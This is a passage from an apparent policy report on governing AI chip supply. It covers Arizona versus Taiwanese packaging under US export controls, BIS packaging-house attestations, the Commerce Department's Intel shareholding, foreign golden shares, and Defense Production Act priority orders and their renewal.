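TSMC's own plans are less advanced. In January 2026 it was still applying for a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. By April it had started construction, and a senior executive said it aimed to open the plant in 2029, according to UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. The project also needed money from TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan. In July Taiwan's Department of Investment Review approved a $20 billion payment to the Arizona subsidiary for a fab and a packaging plant, according to Han (2026), *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip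 Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* cites a report that TSMC may build four packaging plants in Arizona, but TSMC hasn't confirmed it.

Wafers from Phoenix may still be flown to Taiwan after Amkor's plant opens. UDN expects Amkor and SPIL, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese packaging group ASE, to build lines for the substrate part of CoWoS, while TSMC does the harder chip-on-wafer part. If Amkor does only the substrate part for AI chips, the flights will have to continue until TSMC's packaging plant is ready.

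Intel is the exception because it already does advanced packaging in Rio Rancho, New Mexico. One of its methods, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of a large interposer. Intel also packages dies that other companies make. But Nvidia designed Blackwell for CoWoS, so Nvidia would have to redesign and retest the package before Intel could take over.

### Following a wafer from Phoenix

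Suppose TSMC's Arizona fab finishes a 25-wafer lot of Blackwell dies. At a 60% yield, the lot contains about 950 good dies, enough for 475 B200s.

While the wafers are in Phoenix, moving them requires no export licence. They become an export when they leave for Taiwan. The shipper normally has to file an electronic declaration listing the value, contents and recipient, and customs officers can open the boxes at the airport without a warrant.

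The shipment apparently needs no licence, unless TSMC knows that the chips are for a Chinese company. Taiwan isn't among the destinations for which the November 2026 rule requires one, and Nvidia is an approved designer.

If Nvidia instead sent the wafers to a packaging plant in Malaysia, they would fall under the new licence requirement for that country. But BIS kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. According to National Law Review, it is still available for the five newly restricted countries in some circumstances. As BIS set it out in 2025, the exception covers the development, production or storage of advanced chips by private companies that are located outside Macau and the D:5 countries and have no headquarters or ultimate parent there. An approved or authorized designer must have designed the most powerful chips. The exception would cover shipping the wafers to the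 packaging plant, but not selling the finished processors to a Malaysian cloud company.

In Taiwan, TSMC joins the dies to memory from South Korea. The finished processors are then subject to the same licence rules as any others made in Taiwan. They don't need a licence to go to a data centre in Texas, but they do need one to go to a Malaysian cloud company or a buyer in Shanghai.

For American export law, it therefore makes little difference today whether packaging turns an American die into a Taiwanese product. The Export Administration Regulations cover the processor wherever it goes if it is still American, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers it if it has become Taiwanese. Under that rule, a chip also stays subject to the regulations after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review.

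The distinction would matter if a court struck down the FDPR. A foreign product with American parts would then be subject to the regulations only if the controlled parts exceeded a set share of its value, usually 25%. A leading-edge wafer costs very roughly $20,000, so the two dies in a B200 cost about $1,000 to make, while the processor sells for more than $30,000. BIS would have to use the dies' market value instead of their manufacturing cost, and nobody knows that value because Nvidia doesn't sell them unpackaged. But most of the processor's price comes from memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit, so the dies could well fall below 25%.

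BIS has already removed this threshold for chips that the supplier knows will go to a data centre covered by the new control on Chinese customers, according to Morrison Foerster. For other sales, packaging in Taiwan would weaken the legal fallback that an American fab provides. But BIS could still require a licence to export the dies from Phoenix, and use it to set conditions on where the finished processors went.

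### What packaging houses must prove

BIS also regulates packaging houses wherever they are. Under the 2025 Foundry Due Diligence Rule, an approved packaging house can overcome the presumption that a chip is a controlled data-centre chip by attesting to the chip's transistor count.

BIS initially approved 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, after checking their ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. Other companies can apply if they package or test chips or credibly plan to, unless they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS approves companies rather than individual plants, so an attestation from Amkor in South Korea counts as much as one from Amkor in Arizona. A company that BIS turns down can keep packaging chips, but its attestation won't overcome the presumption.

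Nobody has to count individual transistors. BIS uses an approximation for each die and adds up the dies in the package:

approximate transistor count = transistors that fit in a square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

The limit of 30 billion applies to the whole package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS needs information from the packaging house because a foundry that looked at one die could conclude that the chip was harmless, while a packaging house was joining four of them. A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 29 million transistors in a square millimetre, so a single die would need more than 1,000 square millimetres to reach 30 billion, which is larger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 5-nanometre process fits about 140 million transistors in a square millimetre, so a die of about 215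 square millimetres is enough.

The 2026 rule closed this route to designers that are based in China or the other listed countries, or have parent companies there. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that small designers without approved status had relied on the route most. BIS was worried that Chinese companies would set up fronts in Southeast Asia and order chips just below the transistor limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Six of the 24 approved packaging houses are South Korean, so they could lose business.

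These checks do little to control the most powerful processors. Nvidia doesn't claim a B200 is below the limits, so no packaging house has to attest to its transistor count. The attestations help BIS find controlled chips that someone has disguised as ordinary ones. American agents trying to verify an attestation have no better access to a packaging plant in Taiwan than to a fab there.

### What the government loses in Taiwan

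The table compares the government's powers over a wafer in Phoenix with its powers over the finished processor. A "rated order" is a government-backed order that an American supplier must fill before ordinary ones.

| Power | Wafer in Phoenix | Processor at a Taiwanese plant | Processor at an Arizona plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search and seizure | Yes, but only of dies | Only with Taiwan's help | Yes |
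| Count of finished processors | No | Only from companies' reports | Yes, from the plant's records |
| Supervised key installation | Only for keys written at a wafer test there | Only with Taiwan's consent | Yes, if Congress authorises it |
| Rated orders | Yes, for wafers | No | Yes, for packaging |

Seizing chips is much less useful when they are packaged abroad. Agents can hold wafers in Phoenix to keep them from a suspected smuggler, but a government that wants more computing power for itself can't use the wafers until they are packaged. It would have to send them to Taiwan and rely on Taiwan's government to let the finished processors leave.

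Losing the final count matters because someone at the packaging plant could divert working processors and report them as defective. Suppose Arizona exports a million good Blackwell dies in a year, enough for 500,000 processors. With a packaging yield of 98%, TSMC would deliver 490,000. If someone at the plant reported a yield of 96% and sold the difference, 10,000 B200s would disappear, with a total of about 360 million TPP. That is 30 times the November threshold for data centres with Chinese customers. The records in Phoenix would cover only the dies shipped, not the processors made from them.

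A designer could have the chips' private keys installed at wafer test, before the wafers leave Phoenix, while an American inspector watches. But the complete processor usually goes through another test after packaging, and the test machine might still be able to change fuses or reopen debugging access. The inspector in Phoenix couldn't rule this out unless the chip permanently locked those functions after the first test.

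A rated order for wafers would also achieve little on its own. TSMC's Arizona fab could make the government's wafers first, but they would then wait in the ordinary queue for CoWoS packaging in Taiwan.

The government could recover some of this control without a domestic packaging plant. BIS could require a licence for dies going to Taiwan and make the exporter report how many processors came back, how many went elsewhere and how many failed. Customs officers could check the returning processors at the port, as they can with H200s on their way to China. These steps would narrow the gap in the count, but the government would still depend on the Taiwanese plant's figures for processors that failed or went elsewhere.

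### Packaging at home with memory from South Korea

A CoWoS plant in Arizona would give American officials jurisdiction over the finished processors, even if the dies came from a foreign fab. If TSMC flew dies from Hsinchu to Phoenix for packaging, agents could inspect and count the processors there. A packaging plant can therefore give officials more control than a fab whose wafers leave the country. But designers have little reason to send Taiwanese dies to Arizona unless capacity in Taiwan runs short or tariffs make it worthwhile. UDN suggests that TSMC wants to avoid a duty of at least 15% on chips that return from Taiwan. The January 2026 duty exempts chips for American data centres, however, so that saving depends on future tariffs.

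A domestic packaging plant would still need memory, most of which would come from South Korea. If the memory ran out, the plant would have to stop, however many working dies it had in storage. Most of its substrates would also come from Asia, mainly from Japanese and Taiwanese companies.

Imported memory limits the government's power to obtain processors in an emergency, though it doesn't weaken inspections, because American law applies to the stacks once they arrive in Arizona. BIS can use the FDPR to stop SK Hynix from selling certain memory to China, but not to make it sell to Arizona. South Korea's government could also restrict exports if its own companies ran short. Allies have restricted exports to each other before, as in 2019, when Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed during a dispute over wartime forced labour.

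The United States could store a few months' supply of memory, though memory stacks lose value quickly as chip designers move to newer types. Domestic production would be a more lasting solution. Micron plans to start production at a new memory fab in Idaho in 2027. SK Hynix plans to open a plant in Indiana in 2028 to assemble memory stacks, but the memory dies would still come from South Korea.

Packaging companies are also expanding in South Korea. In November 2026 Amkor began work on a new building in Gwangju for AI chips, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026). Designers will have another place abroad to send their dies, close to the factories that make the memory.

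## What control does a government get by owning shares in a chipmaker?

A government can buy part of a chipmaker, as well as act on it from outside through export licences, subpoenas and inspections. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department became Intel's largest shareholder. President Trump wrote that the country now "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*.

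Shares would matter for compute governance if they let the government refuse a foundry customer, require a feature in a chip, see production data or redirect output to a buyer it prefers. The Intel contract gives the Commerce Department none of these powers. Some other governments have board seats or vetoes, which give them more control.

### The Intel agreement

Intel published the contract with its *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a report to American securities regulators. The company agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares for $8.87 billion, or $20.47 each. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel. About $5.7 billion came from the company's grant under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American fabs. The other $3.2 billion had been awarded for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government.

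Commerce received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed on 27 August. Intel put the other 158.7 million in escrow and releases one to Commerce for every $20 of Secure Enclave money it receives. Commerce can't vote or sell these shares until Intel releases them. If the programme ends before Intel has received all the money, Commerce gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest.

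Intel's press release called the stake passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to *Intel details everything that could go wrong with US taking a 10%*. A few days before the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the government would hold non-voting shares, as Fortune (2025) reported. The final contract gives Commerce votes but mostly dictates how to cast them. It must support every nominee and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and oppose all others. It may vote freely only on proposals that would:

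- break the agreement or the attached warrant
- end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government
- seriously harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant

Commerce also never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. But if a shareholder proposed that Intel build location checks into all its data-centre chips, and the board opposed the idea, none of the exceptions seems to apply. Commerce would then have to vote against the checks, even if its officials at BIS wanted them.

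Being free to vote its shares as it liked wouldn't give the government much control either. Shareholders in a Delaware company such as Intel elect directors and approve mergers, but the directors and managers choose the company's customers and products. Delaware law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect some formal records, such as board minutes, but these don't show how many wafers a fab made for each customer.

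The warrant is the only part of the deal aimed directly at the fabs. It lets Commerce buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51% before late August 2030. At the closing price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, Commerce would gain about $10.2 billion by using the warrant, at the expense of the other shareholders. That gives Intel a strong reason to keep its fabs, but Commerce can't use the warrant to block a sale, and it wouldn't deter one if Intel's share price fell below $20.

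Commerce can change the contract without Intel's consent if a new federal statute requires it, so Congress could order Commerce to add a right to production data. But Congress could just as easily require the data from every fab in the country, including those where the government owns no shares.

### The holding in late 2026

Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that Intel released about 24 million escrowed shares in the nine months to 26 September 2026. If Commerce had sold none of its shares, it could vote at least 299 million by then, or about 6% of Intel's roughly five billion shares. The announced 9.9% included every share in escrow.

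The percentage also fell because Intel sold new shares to other investors. In August 2026 it priced 210.5 million shares at $95 each to raise $20 billion, and Commerce didn't buy any, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*.

The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) puts the government's stake at $27.1 billion on 1 December, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June. Both figures include the escrowed shares. Without them, the December value was about $18.7 billion, still more than three times the $5.7 billion Intel received at closing.

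Since late August 2026 Commerce has been free to sell its shares, but only through offerings to many investors, so it can't transfer the whole block to a company of its choice.

### Which grant conditions did Washington give up?

Before the share deal, Commerce's contract with Intel imposed real duties. The November 2024 award offered up to $7.865 billion for American fabs, and Commerce paid in instalments as Intel finished buildings or reached production targets. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists what changed.

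| Duty under the 2024 award | After August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before each payment | Removed |
| Share part of any unusually high cash flow from the projects | Removed |
| Follow the award's workforce policies | Removed, except where other law requires them |
| Generally avoid share buybacks for five years | Replaced by a ban on using CHIPS money for buybacks or dividends |
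| Avoid a change of control involving prohibited persons or "foreign entities of concern" | Remains |
| Limit expansion of chipmaking in certain foreign countries | Remains |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Remains |
| Spend the award only on facilities in the United States | Remains |

The CHIPS Act itself requires the limits on foreign expansion. For ten years, a company that takes the money may not materially expand advanced chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If Intel breaks the remaining rules, Commerce may be able to reclaim some or all of the award. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the deal had removed clawbacks from the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*. The removed clawbacks were presumably penalties for missing project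 targets, since those for breaking the remaining rules still apply, according to Intel's filing.

In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Intel, which had promised to invest over $100 billion in return for the original award, no longer had to build the planned fabs. She also asked why the government had given up an independent vote. Warren supports public shareholdings in principle and had earlier co-sponsored an amendment that would have required Commerce to take warrants, shares or senior debt in exchange for CHIPS money.

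The Commerce Department lost its best means of making Intel build on time, which matters for domestic capacity because Intel's Ohio factory is already late. But none of the lost conditions let the department choose Intel's customers or require particular features in Intel's chips. The duties most useful for keeping advanced chipmaking out of China are still in force.

Commerce lost more in bargaining power. In August 2025 it was withholding billions of dollars from Intel, which badly needed cash, and Intel's directors accepted terms they considered unattractive. Commerce could have asked for monthly wafer counts by customer, or for inspectors' access to the fabs. Reporting duties are a normal part of a grant, so these demands would probably have been easier to defend in court than a demand for shares. Now that Commerce has paid the $5.7 billion, it can withhold only the remaining Secure Enclave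 money.

TSMC also has a CHIPS award of up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona fabs. Commerce isn't known to have exchanged any of it for shares. Conditions on that money could be more useful for controlling AI chips, because TSMC's Arizona fab already makes AI dies and Intel's fabs mostly don't.

### Board seats and golden shares

Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in 1987 and originally owned almost half of it. The government's National Development Fund still owns about 6.4%, similar to the share of Intel's votes that Commerce holds, but the fund also has a representative on TSMC's ten-member board. Taiwanese company law lets a government shareholder replace its representative at any time.

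The Taiwanese government's director sees board papers and can question managers about major investments, including new fabs abroad. But boards seldom discuss individual customers, and the other nine directors can outvote this one. Taiwan's main powers over the company come from its laws, such as its limits on exporting chip technology.

Even a larger holding may not let a state choose the managers. France and Italy together own more than a quarter of STMicroelectronics, which makes chips for cars and industry. In 2025, after the supervisory board rejected Italy's candidate for a seat, Italy's finance minister withdrew his support for the chief executive, Jean-Marc Chery, but Chery kept his job.

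Japan has sought a stronger right in Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that is building a 2-nanometre fab in Hokkaido and plans mass production in 2027. The government supplies most of its funding. In the 2025 financial year it also began buying shares, starting with ¥100 billion, under a plan that includes a golden share, which gives its holder a veto over specified company decisions regardless of the size of the holding. Japan's main purpose is to prevent unwanted parties from acquiring the company or its technology. The veto could block a foreign takeover, but an ordinary order from a foreign chip designer would not normally need the government's approval.

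The United States obtained a golden share of its own, in US Steel, in June 2025 as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel needs the president's consent to move production or jobs abroad, cut its promised investment, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or close certain plants. The president can also appoint a director.

In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Lutnick told the company that the administration would use its golden share to prevent this. Commerce has no contractual right to veto a similar decision at Intel, such as closing a fab in Oregon.

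The table shows what each arrangement would let a government do. The last row describes a hypothetical chipmaker whose charter gives the government a golden share like the one in US Steel.

| Right | Refuse a customer | Require a feature | See production data | Redirect output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's Intel shares | No | No | No | No |
| Intel's original CHIPS award | No, though it limits some foreign research and licensing partners | No | Only progress on funded projects | No |
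| Taiwan's shares and board seat in TSMC | One vote in ten, if the board votes on it | One vote in ten, if the board votes on it | What managers show the board | One vote in ten, if the board votes on it |
| Japan's golden share in Rapidus | Not an ordinary customer | No | Not through the veto | No |
| US Steel-style golden share in a chipmaker | Only if the charter lists it | Only if the charter lists it | Only with a separate right to information | Could stop production from moving abroad |

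A golden share written for compute governance could require government consent for more decisions. For example, a chipmaker might need consent before accepting a foundry customer that BIS hasn't approved or making an accelerator without a usage meter. But a veto can only block decisions. Making the company fill the government's orders first would require a separate contract or the compulsory priority that some laws provide. The veto would also bind only one company. If Intel refused a designer at the government's request, the designer could go to TSMC.

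A government's ability to own shares in a chipmaker doesn't depend much on where the company's fabs are. Norway's oil fund owns shares in TSMC, although TSMC has no fab in Norway. Commerce's Intel shares likewise cover the whole company, including its factories abroad, and a vote at Intel's annual meeting carries the same weight wherever the company makes its chips. One of those foreign operations is an Irish manufacturing venture, in which Intel bought out its partner's 49% interest in April 2026 (Intel, 2026).

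Most shareholder rights therefore don't count as added reach, but a domestic fab may make them easier to obtain. Intel accepted the government as a shareholder because it wanted subsidies for American factories, and Nippon Steel accepted the golden share because Washington could block its purchase of an American company.

### Other American stakes

By July 2026 the US government had many holdings, but no agency kept a complete list. Fortune counted 17 positions through the Commerce Department, seven through Defense, six through the Development Finance Corporation and two through Energy, according to Asianet Newsable. Most were outside the chip industry, in fields such as rare earths.

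After Intel, the government's investment closest to chipmaking is probably in xLight, an American start-up developing lasers for lithography machines. In December 2025 Commerce announced a preliminary agreement to put up to $150 million into xLight in exchange for shares. If the technology works, a stake could give the government some influence over a future supplier to fabs, but xLight doesn't make chips, so it has no foundry customers to turn away. The government has also bought shares in several quantum computing companies, whose machines don't train today's AI models.

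The U.S. government isn't known to own shares in TSMC or Nvidia, the companies that matter most for AI chips.

### Influence without a contractual right

Officials can get a company to do what they want even when no contract requires it to. In 2009, before the government took about 60% of General Motors, the Obama administration said it would lend the company more money only if its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, left. GM needed the loans to survive.

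The Intel deal began similarly. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later, and Trump then praised him. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, called Intel's finance chief with the government's terms. According to Intel's notes of the call, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the board could refuse, but he couldn't predict the consequences.

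The notes became public through a shareholder's lawsuit and a WIRED report, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. Intel's lawyers say the two sides did negotiate and the directors obtained better terms. Even so, the government applied this pressure before it owned any Intel shares, by withholding a grant and publicly attacking the chief executive.

Owning the shares may have made later contact between the government and Intel more routine. Before Intel announced its stock sale in August 2026, Tan called Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). The share agreement did not require Lutnick's approval. The call may have been a courtesy to the largest shareholder, but it suggests that Tan wanted to know Lutnick's view before acting.

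Officials might also help Intel find customers. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* reports that, according to notes of the August 2025 call, Shapiro asked the board to consider what a friendly administration could do for the company, "including with customers". Nvidia later invested $5 billion in Intel, though there is no public evidence that the government ordered it to. If officials persuaded Nvidia or another designer to move AI chip production from Taiwan to Intel's fabs, inspectors could examine more of the world's production on American soil. The shares would then have increased the government's power indirectly, by giving it a financial reason to promote a domestic fab.

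Nvidia's case suggests that a government doesn't need shares for any of this. The company's board had recently forced out Jensen Huang as chief executive, and on 17 November 2026 its chairman said it had no plans to bring him back. Trump publicly urged the directors to rehire him, and they did on 23 November. According to Kasanmascheff, Nvidia said senior US officials had assured the board that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Trump said he had persuaded the directors. Nvidia also depends on the government for export licences, and in 2025 it agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China in return for permission to sell the chip there.

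Informal pressure is a poor basis for compute governance. Officials might get Intel to drop a suspicious customer with a phone call, but the next administration may not do the same, and outsiders can't check what the company promised. Officials can also use such pressure for purposes that have little to do with chips.

### The regulator as investor

Lutnick oversees both the Intel shares and BIS's export controls. Every $1 change in Intel's share price changes the value of the government's shares outside escrow by about $300 million. If BIS refuses Intel a large sale to China, the refusal lowers the value of its own department's investment. Stricter rules for TSMC might raise that value by sending customers to Intel.

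The same problem arises at the Patent and Trademark Office, another part of Commerce, where the stake could harm Intel as well as favour it. The office's director has tightened the policy on which patent challenges it will hear, and one case involves possible government control of a Chinese display maker, Tianma. The journalist Michael Shapiro reports in *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* that lawyers wondered whether Intel could face similar objections.

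The president may have a personal interest too. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to ethics filings that Asianet Newsable cites. The White House says his children manage his assets in a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

The government's shares in Intel give officials a reason to prefer Intel to TSMC or Samsung. Defenders of the deal can answer that the government has always had a financial interest in the companies it regulates, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits, a larger share than its 6% of Intel. But the tax applies to all profitable companies, so it gives officials little reason to prefer one of them. Commerce could reduce the conflict of interest by moving the shares to an agency with no role in export controls. The Treasury's holdings after the 2008 financial crisis had a dedicated inspector general and congressional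 oversight, which today's holdings lack.

Intel warned investors in an August 2025 filing that a large government stake could bring extra restrictions abroad, for example under foreign subsidy laws, and could cause adverse reactions from customers and foreign governments. Intel made 76% of its revenue outside the United States in fiscal 2024. Foundry customers have particular reason to worry, because they have to trust Intel with their unreleased designs.

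The lack of information rights should reassure customers somewhat, since Commerce can't use its shares to demand their design files. TSMC's history is also encouraging, because it has always had a state shareholder and still became the main foundry for Apple, Nvidia and many of their competitors. But Taiwan's government hasn't usually told foreign customers what chips they may sell, while Washington often does. A Chinese or Gulf designer might therefore distrust Intel more than TSMC, although much of that distrust would come from American export rules and would exist even without the shares.

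It is too early to tell how customers have reacted. Intel has since sold its new shares and announced an outside 18A customer, so the stake hasn't deterred everyone. The later fall in Intel's share price coincided with a wider decline in technology stocks.

The courts may still undo the deal. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in Delaware in March 2026, and Commerce had the case moved to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). He argues that the directors gave up shares for money Intel had already been promised and that Commerce had no power to demand them. Commerce replies that the CHIPS Act lets it make whatever transactions are necessary. A former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the suit as a challenge that Congress seemed unable to make.

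By May, Intel's directors and the Commerce Department had both asked the court to dismiss the case. If Paisner wins, the government could lose its shares. Intel would still be subject to the CHIPS Act's limits on expansion in China as long as it kept the grant, because those limits come from the statute.

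## When can a government put its own orders first at a chip fab?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies fill defence orders before all others, whether or not the government owns shares in them. The government could use it at Intel, where it is the largest shareholder, and at TSMC's Arizona fab, where it has no known stake.

Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that three parts of the act survive. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III pays for new production capacity, and Title VII includes powers to collect information and approve agreements between companies. Congress let the harsher wartime powers, such as requisitioning property and capping prices, lapse after the Korean War.

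"National defense" here covers military and energy production, military and infrastructure aid to other countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and emergency preparedness. After the 2017 hurricanes, the disaster agency FEMA placed 515 priority contracts and orders in about three months to build housing and restore electricity. In 2022, the Biden administration used Title I to relieve an infant formula shortage. AI processors for defending the power grid against hackers would probably qualify too.

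But under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Department can use its Title I powers over chips only for programmes that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate for national defence.

### Two grades of rated order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also controls US chip exports, runs the priority system for industrial goods. An order with a "DO" rating goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and an order with a "DX" rating goes ahead of both. The Defense Department keeps DX for a short list of programmes, such as ballistic missile submarines. DO ratings are routine, and the department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year.

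A rated order has to state its rating and a delivery date. The supplier then has 15 working days to answer a DO order, or 10 for a DX order. In most cases it must accept, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. It must also put the rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

Under the regulations, a supplier may refuse a rated order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the product. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. These exemptions make a rated order a poor way to change a chip's design. For example, if the government ordered Blackwell dies with a usage meter, Nvidia could refuse because it doesn't sell them.

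A company that wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of $10,000, which is trivial for TSMC, but the managers responsible could go to prison for up to a year. Companies also have a reason to comply willingly, because the act protects them from lawsuits when priority orders delay other customers' orders. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets delivered late during the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court held that the act could excuse delays caused by military priorities, even when officials had requested priority informally.

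### Allocation and the civilian market

While a rated order helps one buyer, the allocation power lets the president decide how a whole supply is divided, "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate. BIS could tell a fab to hold back capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. It could also direct a company to do something or stop doing it, or cap how much of a material may go to a particular use.

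Governments have rarely gone this far since the Korean War, when officials rationed steel, copper and aluminium. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA used the power to keep certain masks and medical gloves in the country by requiring exporters to get its approval before shipping them.

The president must make two findings before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

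The statute requires the president to make these findings only for controlling the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as required before any use of Title I, which seems too broad. The Pentagon could hardly place hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year if each one needed a presidential finding of scarcity.

### Money, surveys and agreements between rivals

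Under Title III the government can lend to manufacturers, guarantee their loans, promise to buy their output, subsidise them or install equipment in their factories. For purchases and subsidies, the president must first find that the item is essential, that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the purchase or subsidy is the best way to meet the need. If the actions under one finding would cost more than $50 million, Congress must authorise them. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall.

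The fund that pays for this work can carry over only $750 million from year to year, while TSMC sent its Arizona subsidiary $20 billion for one fab and a packaging plant. Title III money could therefore help a substrate supplier expand, but it couldn't pay for a leading-edge fab of close to the usual size. That could change if Congress agreed to the Pentagon's request for about $30.4 billion in 2027, although the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are for chemicals, minerals and missiles.

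The definition of a "domestic source" is a further obstacle for AI chips. For a contract on critical technology, the company must do substantially all of the work in the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia, and buy substantially all of the components from companies that do the same. A contract for wafers from Arizona might meet that test, but the test would be hard to meet for finished processors because their memory comes mostly from South Korea.

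Title VII lets the government demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it needs the answers to administer the act. BIS uses this power to survey defence suppliers. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. BIS could use a similar survey to ask TSMC how many wafers its Arizona fab starts for each customer. Commerce would have to connect the questions to defence supply, and it must generally keep the answers confidential, so it couldn't simply turn them into a public register of AI chips.

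Finally, the government can approve voluntary agreements between competitors, which give them a defence against antitrust and contract claims. Trump used this power for munitions makers (Defense Daily, *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*). Chipmakers could use such an agreement to plan who would get wafers from American fabs during a blockade of Taiwan. Without one, competitors who met to divide scarce capacity would risk prosecution.

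### An act that keeps expiring

All of this depends on a law that was due to expire within days in early December 2026.

Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, but it missed the deadline of 30 September 2025. Most of the act lapsed until 12 November, when a funding law revived it through January 2026. The annual defence act then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

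The stopgap funding law of September 2026 extended it again, from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026, section 2004). Trump signed the bill on 2 September (The National Law Review, 2026).

On 3 December, Congress still had to pass full-year spending bills or another stopgap (The Rio Times, 2026, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee that writes the spending bills, expected a stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). That stopgap could extend the act again, as the September one did, but Congress doesn't have to include an extension.

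The Pentagon would keep some powers during a short lapse of the Defense Production Act. The act's provisions on liability and voluntary agreements have no expiry date, and it preserves obligations that companies took on before the lapse. The Selective Service Act, better known for the military draft, also lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces' own use. The Pentagon relied on this and similar laws in the Gulf War, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed. But a civilian agency couldn't use the Selective Service Act to get AI processors for itself.

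The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would end this series of short extensions by renewing the law until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The House bill would raise the fund's carry-over limit to $2 billion and require notice to Congress, instead of its approval, for purchases and subsidies above $100 million.

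The bill would also restrict Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing priorities and allocations only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts this condition in the subsection on controlling the civilian market. On that wording, the Pentagon could still place ordinary rated orders without an emergency. A president could also meet the condition by declaring a national emergency, but would then have to use the powers to address that emergency.

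The bill would separately bar the government from controlling the general distribution of a material for more than a year, or about 18 months if the president reported to Congress that he needed longer. This limit would be harder to avoid. It would give the government enough time to deal with a sudden chip shortage, but not let it ration AI processors permanently. The bill would also allow Title I to be used only when "necessary" for national defence, rather than "necessary or appropriate", and raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

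### A rated order for 50,000 processors

Suppose the Defense Department wants 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors for a new data centre and gives its contract with Nvidia a DO rating. Nvidia would accept the order and place its own rated order for the wafers with TSMC's Arizona subsidiary in Phoenix. The department couldn't usefully send its order straight to the fab, because the fab makes wafers, not processors.

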